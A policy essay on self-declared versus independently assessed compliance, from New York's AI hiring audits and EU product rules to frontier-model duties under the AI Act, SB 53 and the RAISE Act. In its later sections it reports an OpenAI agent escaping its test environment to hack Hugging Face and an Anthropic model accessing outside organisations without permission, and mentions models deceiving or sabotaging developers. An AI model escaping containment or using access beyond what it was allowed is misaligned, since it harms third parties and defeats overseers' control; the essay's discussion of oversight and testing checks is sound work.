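Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The law applies only if the tool's score replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor. If two employers use the same software, the one that says its recruiters give the score less weight would need no audit. Other employers may use no such tool, or may have done the audit and kept it private. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

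Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may not have published them. Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results, since the city's fines reach at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants bring a much larger discrimination claim. The students could only read what employers had published, and had no re-checks like those in Gujarat, which could distinguish clean plants from false reports.

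The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

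The city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including some with the bias auditor's independence. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including better reviews of bias audits. But it declined to look into why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that didn't rely on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found.

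### What inspections of CE-marked products can tell us

Public authorities in the EU test toys, electrical goods and other products whose makers have declared conformity themselves. Inspectors tend to choose products they already suspect, so the failure rates from these inspections are a poor measure of how reliable self-declaration is.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 10,000 products on the market are faulty, and that inspectors are six times as likely to pick a faulty product as a sound one. About 40% of the products they test will then fail, although only 10% of the market is faulty. Inspectors have good reason to choose this way, since they want to remove dangerous products. But the same caution will apply to the first inspections under the AI Act. If an authority examines ten hiring tools after complaints and six fail, that does not show that 60% of all hiring tools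 break the law. To estimate the overall rate, the authority would also have to examine some tools chosen at random.

### Which parts of an assessment scheme matter

The first change would be to stop providers from choosing their own assessors. Under the AI Act, a provider that needs a notified body can choose any body designated for its type of product, and pays it directly. This is the same conflict of interest that Gujarat had under its old rules, although notified bodies are supervised more closely than those auditors were. An authority could instead assign the notified body and pay it from a pool funded by providers. The fee would have to cover real testing. The accusations against Delve suggest that an audit priced below the cost of the tests it should include is a warning sign.

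Random re-checks would probably do the most for products that vendors assess themselves. A vendor that cares only about money will make a false claim if its gain exceeds the penalty it can expect:

gain > p × d × F

To deter a false claim, the penalty multiplied by the chance of a re-check and by the chance that the re-check finds the fault must exceed what the vendor gains. If a false claim earns the vendor €100,000 and an authority re-checks 20% of vendors and never misses a fault, the penalty must exceed €500,000. New York's city reviewers found one problem where the state found 17. If all 17 were real and the state missed none, the city reviewers had about a 6% chance of finding a fault, and penalties would have had to exceed 17 times the gain even if they had reviewed every company. Spending on reviewers' skill may therefore be more effective than spending on more reviews.

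With a public register, the students would not have had to search 391 websites. The AI Act's database will improve on New York's law by also showing which providers have claimed the exception in Article 6(3). But a vendor that decides its product is outside the listed areas won't register it, so some null compliance will remain.

What an audit covers and how long it stays valid should depend on the product. A New York bias audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, so its report can show no problems even if the tool rejects too many older applicants. Yearly renewal is sensible for software that changes often, but it can come too late if the vendor retrains its model a week after the audit. Davies has similarly said that the Pentagon's programme should focus less on assessments at a single point in time. For a CV-ranking tool, the certificate should name the version and lapse when a change could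 affect who gets rejected.

Liability costs the state almost nothing until someone investigates a signed statement, and the Pentagon now relies on it heavily. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* (2026) points out that a contractor's signed self-assessment is a representation to the government, and the Illumina settlement shows that a false one can be expensive. But Gujarat's auditors could lose their licences for false reports, and that threat did little while nobody re-measured the pollution. Liability works best when someone is likely to discover the lie, such as an inspector or an employee with a reason to report it.

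### The case for letting vendors declare compliance themselves

Self-declaration is cheaper and faster than outside assessment, and the vendor already has the data and the staff who know the product. A company that updates its hiring tool every month can rerun its own tests each time. If it had to wait for an outside assessor, it might postpone a correction that would make the tool fairer.

The EU would also need enough notified bodies, but DEKRA's accreditation covers only biometric systems. If the EU required outside assessment for every hiring, credit and education tool in December 2027, it could easily repeat the Pentagon's mistake of setting a date before enough assessors were available. Large vendors would probably get the first appointments, and small ones would have to wait or leave the market.

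For most of these tools, self-declaration with random re-checks seems better than outside assessment of every vendor. If 1,000 vendors assess themselves and an authority orders re-checks of 200 chosen at random, it needs a fifth as many assessors, and every vendor still knows it could be checked. The argument is weaker where a single failure can cause serious, irreversible harm, such as an arrest based on a faulty face-recognition match. Outside assessment before sale is more useful in those cases, even if it delays some good products.

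Neither arrangement exists yet for the high-risk uses in Annex III. The Act lets authorities inspect these tools once the duties apply, but does not require them to re-check a random sample.

### What an assessor can test when there is no standard

Without a standard, an assessor can still check facts, such as whether a CV-ranking tool keeps usable logs. If the vendor reports that the tool wrongly rejects 8% of qualified applicants, the assessor can repeat the test. They can also check whether the vendor set its limits before seeing the results.

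Even repeating the same test can be difficult with AI because, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, many systems give different answers to the same input. They would therefore require the measured property to stay stable when conditions change slightly, rather than require identical answers. For the CV tool, the assessor could repeat the test 20 times and report how much the rejection rate varies. The vendor's figure of 8% is a fair description if the rate ranges from 7% to 9%, but if it ranges from 3% to 20%, the vendor may have published a lucky result.

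The assessor can't settle whether 8% is good enough. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that vendors write an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim to its evidence and states the remaining risk. This would help an assessor find the weak step, but not decide how much it matters.

Without standards, it therefore matters more who chooses the assessor. Suppose one notified body accepts a bias test by gender alone, and another also requires results by age. A vendor whose emotion-recognition system works poorly on older faces can go to the first and get a genuine certificate. The vendor has in effect chosen the test it had to pass, even though both bodies did their work honestly and in full.

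Finished standards would narrow this choice but not remove it. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards can specify methods and records but can't set error limits that make sense in every sector, since a miss rate tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want additional standards for particular uses to set those limits.

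## What do these lessons mean for claims about frontier models?

Hardly anyone outside an AI lab can test the lab's claim that its newest model won't escape from the computers it runs on or help someone build a biological weapon, whereas an employer can try out a hiring tool on last year's applications. Such claims matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. No harmonised standards have even been requested for these models, so developers mostly make claims about safety rules they wrote themselves, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have largely built on those rules.

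### What the AI Act requires of a model's developer

The AI Act sets separate duties for models and for products built on them. Under European Commission guidance, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must write technical documentation for the AI Office, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

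Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, though the provider can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks to the EU. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

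Much of this wording is as open to interpretation as the high-risk requirements. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity without defining the term. The Act also provides no conformity assessment, declaration of conformity or CE marking for models, so a developer that calls its model "AI Act certified" can't have an official certificate.

A model's launch date isn't enough to determine which duties apply to it, because the Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large training run as one model. If the first version was on the market before 2 August 2025, the provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply, even for a version it launches today under a new name.

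### What a signature on the Code of Practice proves

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to help developers meet these duties. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. Under that chapter, each provider is expected to write a framework that includes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

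In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor any of the big Chinese developers was on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the law and convince the Commission that its alternative way of complying is adequate.

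By signing the code, a provider signals its "intent to adhere" to it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The signature doesn't show what the provider has done since. For the first year, the Commission promised not to treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they didn't carry out all of them immediately. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise its signature in spring 2026 before it had implemented all of the code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can fine providers that don't fully comply with the Act.

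Signing the code has practical value. The European Commission and the member states have found it adequate, and for companies that adhere to it, the Commission will focus on checking that adherence. But under Article 55, as given in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance only until a harmonised standard appears. A developer that wants to claim more than a signature could say which of the code's measures it has carried out for a named model, by what date, and who checked.

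### What the AI Office has asked since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission still prefers to begin with technical discussions and use these powers only when discussions aren't enough.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing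 a model. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

Two accidents made these questions more pressing. In the summer, an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own through software, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the office found insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

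The Commission has since confirmed that it sent both companies requests about these incidents. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Commission asked about every case in which a model had broken out of its containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. A panel of 60 independent experts contributed questions. The companies' answers aren't public, so a customer who reads that a lab "complies with the AI Act" can't compare that claim with what the lab told the Commission.

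It is also unclear whether the Act covers these accidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that it was uncertain whether the Act applied to the Hugging Face attack, because the Act generally exempts tests before a model's release. The Commission could argue that the Act does apply. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and if the escaped model came from the same training run as one already on sale, the Commission's guidance would treat the two as the same model. Until someone settles this, a developer could have a serious accident in its own laboratory and still claim that it had complied with the Act.

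The EU AI Office is small for this work. About 40 of its 140 staff deal with AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

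### How California makes a company's own rules binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover safeguards, the use of outside assessors, security against theft and the risks of using the models internally.

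SB 53 lists these subjects but lets the developer decide how to address them. It then requires the developer to follow its own framework and bans materially false or misleading statements about doing so, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The FTC treats privacy policies in a similar way, holding companies to the promises they publish even though nobody dictates exactly what those promises must be.

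How well this works depends on the wording of the framework. These three promises are invented:

| Promise in the framework | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|
| An outside team will attack the safeguards for at least ten working days before release | The team's contract and the dates of its work |
| We will not release the model if more than 1 in 1,000 attacks succeeds | The test log and a count |
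| We will apply safeguards appropriate to the risk | Experts who agree on what was appropriate |

If the developer releases the model after six days of testing, it has broken the first promise, and the breach would be easy to prove. The third promise is nearly impossible to break, so a company's lawyers will tend to prefer it. The more careful company, which published a number, can be found in violation of the law in more ways. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

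The penalty is also modest. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's 3% penalty would be $15 million. Damage to reputation may matter more than either penalty, especially for a lab that sells itself on safety.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers then brought it closer to California's law. It also requires large developers to publish a framework and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

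| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Usual time limit for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

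### An ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about how to interpret OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and rated its cybersecurity abilities "High", a level none of its earlier models had reached. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without special safeguards against it deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The group interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards for any model with that cybersecurity rating.

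Fortune reported that OpenAI, in reply, said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human help. It had no definitive test for such autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, and concluded that the model lacked this autonomy.

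OpenAI's reading may be what its staff intended all along, but it would have been much more convincing if the company had corrected the sentence before the release. If a developer can explain afterwards what its framework meant, the framework protects the public only as far as the developer's interpretation allows. Whoever writes a standard shouldn't also be the only judge of its meaning. Avoiding that problem is one advantage that even a mediocre harmonised standard has over a private framework.

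California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was a foreseeable result. This accusation differs from the Midas Project's. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safeguards, so a developer could fully follow a weak framework and still be careless. A court could therefore find OpenAI's safeguards inadequate without finding that OpenAI broke its framework or lied about it.

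### How well companies keep voluntary commitments

Before these laws, researchers could only compare companies' promises with what the companies had published. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the US government, starting in 2023, on matters such as outside testing and reporting a model's limits. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed scoring sheet and looked for public evidence on each point.

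OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. The average score for weight protection was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have some reason to keep security details private. As with New York's bias audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company did nothing or just didn't disclose what it did. A high score doesn't guarantee safe conduct either, because the study measured disclosure. OpenAI topped the list a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

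*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the frameworks in which 12 companies set out their safety promises. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted its competitors' best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

The criteria reflect the researchers' view of good practice, and some methods from older industries may not suit AI. The more useful finding is that companies generally didn't state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or say which abilities would make them pause development. Such promises would be the easiest for an attorney general to enforce under SB 53.

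### Auditors with access to the lab

Outsiders can't fully check a developer's claims from published documents alone. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and co-authors propose giving independent auditors secure access to unpublished information so they can examine a developer's safety and security claims. They want auditors to look at the whole company as well as its models, since a good test result means little if managers can ignore it. Brundage previously worked on policy at OpenAI, founded an institute that promotes such audits, and sits on the panel of experts that advises the European Commission.

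The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers would know how thorough an audit was. Level 1 is an audit of limited length and access, comparable to the best outside testing that labs already allow. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust. Level 4 involves continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and that would be strong enough to support an international treaty. The paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Much of the technology for the top levels still needs to be developed.

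Under this scheme a lab would have to write "audited to Level 1", much as a cloud provider has to say whether its SOC 2 report is Type I or Type II. The label would show how strong the evidence is, but not whether the model is safe enough. Careless advertising could still obscure what the label means, as it did with "FedRAMP Ready".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would go further and require by law that labs have evaluators inside them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

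Evaluators on site could see things they couldn't learn from a finished model, such as failed tests or a version that the company uses internally and never sells. They could also watch the testing environment, where the accidents of summer 2026 began. But someone who spends every day in a lab may come to think like its staff. And if the lab chooses and pays the evaluators, they face the same pressure as Gujarat's pollution auditors did under the old rules.

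Amodei's company already employs many safety researchers and could afford these rules more easily than a small competitor. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. This concern is a fair reason to look closely at who would have to comply and what it would cost them, but it is a weak argument against having evaluators in the labs of the few companies rich enough to train frontier models.

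### A yardstick that labs could outgrow

All these plans need some way of saying how capable a model is. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

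perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. A lower perplexity is better. If the model gives each correct fragment a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and if it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5.

Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is a single number that a lab can calculate easily before anyone has built a product on the model. In past models, better prediction has tended to accompany greater general ability. A regulator would also find a perplexity score much easier to read than a 200-page safety report.

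Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that using it as the measure would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

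Suppose the labs agreed that no model's perplexity on a certain text may fall below 5. A lab could stop at 5.1, then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at finding security flaws. That model might be more dangerous than one at 4.9 without the extra training, but only the model at 4.9 would break the agreement. Labs could also argue over which text to use and how to split it into fragments, because both choices affect the perplexity.

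COMPL-AI had a similar weakness when it scored a chatbot's answers instead of the notice that the law requires. A misleading limit could do more harm than a misleading benchmark, which embarrasses a few vendors. It would give every leading lab a reason to improve its models in the way that the limit fails to measure, and companies that had planned their research around the limit would resist changing it.

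Kaplan's objections don't justify waiting for a perfect measure, because a limit without any measure is only a promise to be careful. It would be safer to combine perplexity with tests of specific dangerous abilities and give all of these measures an expiry date, so that labs had to justify keeping them.

### Would a product-style assessment work?

The case for treating frontier models like medical devices or lifts is fairly strong. A developer would have to complete its evidence before release, when it can still affect the decision to release, and a named person would have to sign for it. The shortage of assessors that stopped the Pentagon's programme should also be less severe, since only a handful of companies train such models. Each can afford a thorough assessment. A failure could also harm people who never bought the product or agreed to the risk, as happened to Hugging Face.

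The first objection is that models change quickly. A lift inspector can assume that the lift will be much the same next month, but a model can gain new abilities after release because its developer trains it further or a customer connects it to better tools. Requiring a new assessment after every change might lead developers to delay safety fixes, while requiring one after only a few changes could leave a certificate valid for a model that has changed since it was assessed.

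Rare failures are a harder problem. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one of every 100,000 tasks. The chance that an assessor who runs 10,000 test tasks sees no such failure is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%

The assessor would probably report a clean result. If customers gave the agent 10 million tasks a day, it would cause about 100 serious failures daily. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below one in 100,000, the assessor would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way in both.

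Assessors are more likely to find faults if they search for them deliberately, as Article 55 already requires developers to do. But this doesn't show how often the faults will occur in normal use. The methods can also go out of date. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If a standard required assessors to rely on last year's monitoring methods, a newer model could get a better result than it deserved.

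An assessment just before sale would also have come too late for the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. Someone should therefore check the testing environment before the developer puts a powerful frontier model in it. This part of the job is much closer to ordinary product safety. An inspector can check whether the test computers have a route to the internet, whether an alarm goes off when a model finds one, and whether a staff member is on duty to shut the model down. These checks don't require agreement on how to measure a model's intelligence, and a lab that passed them could truthfully say so in its advertising, with the date and the inspector's name.
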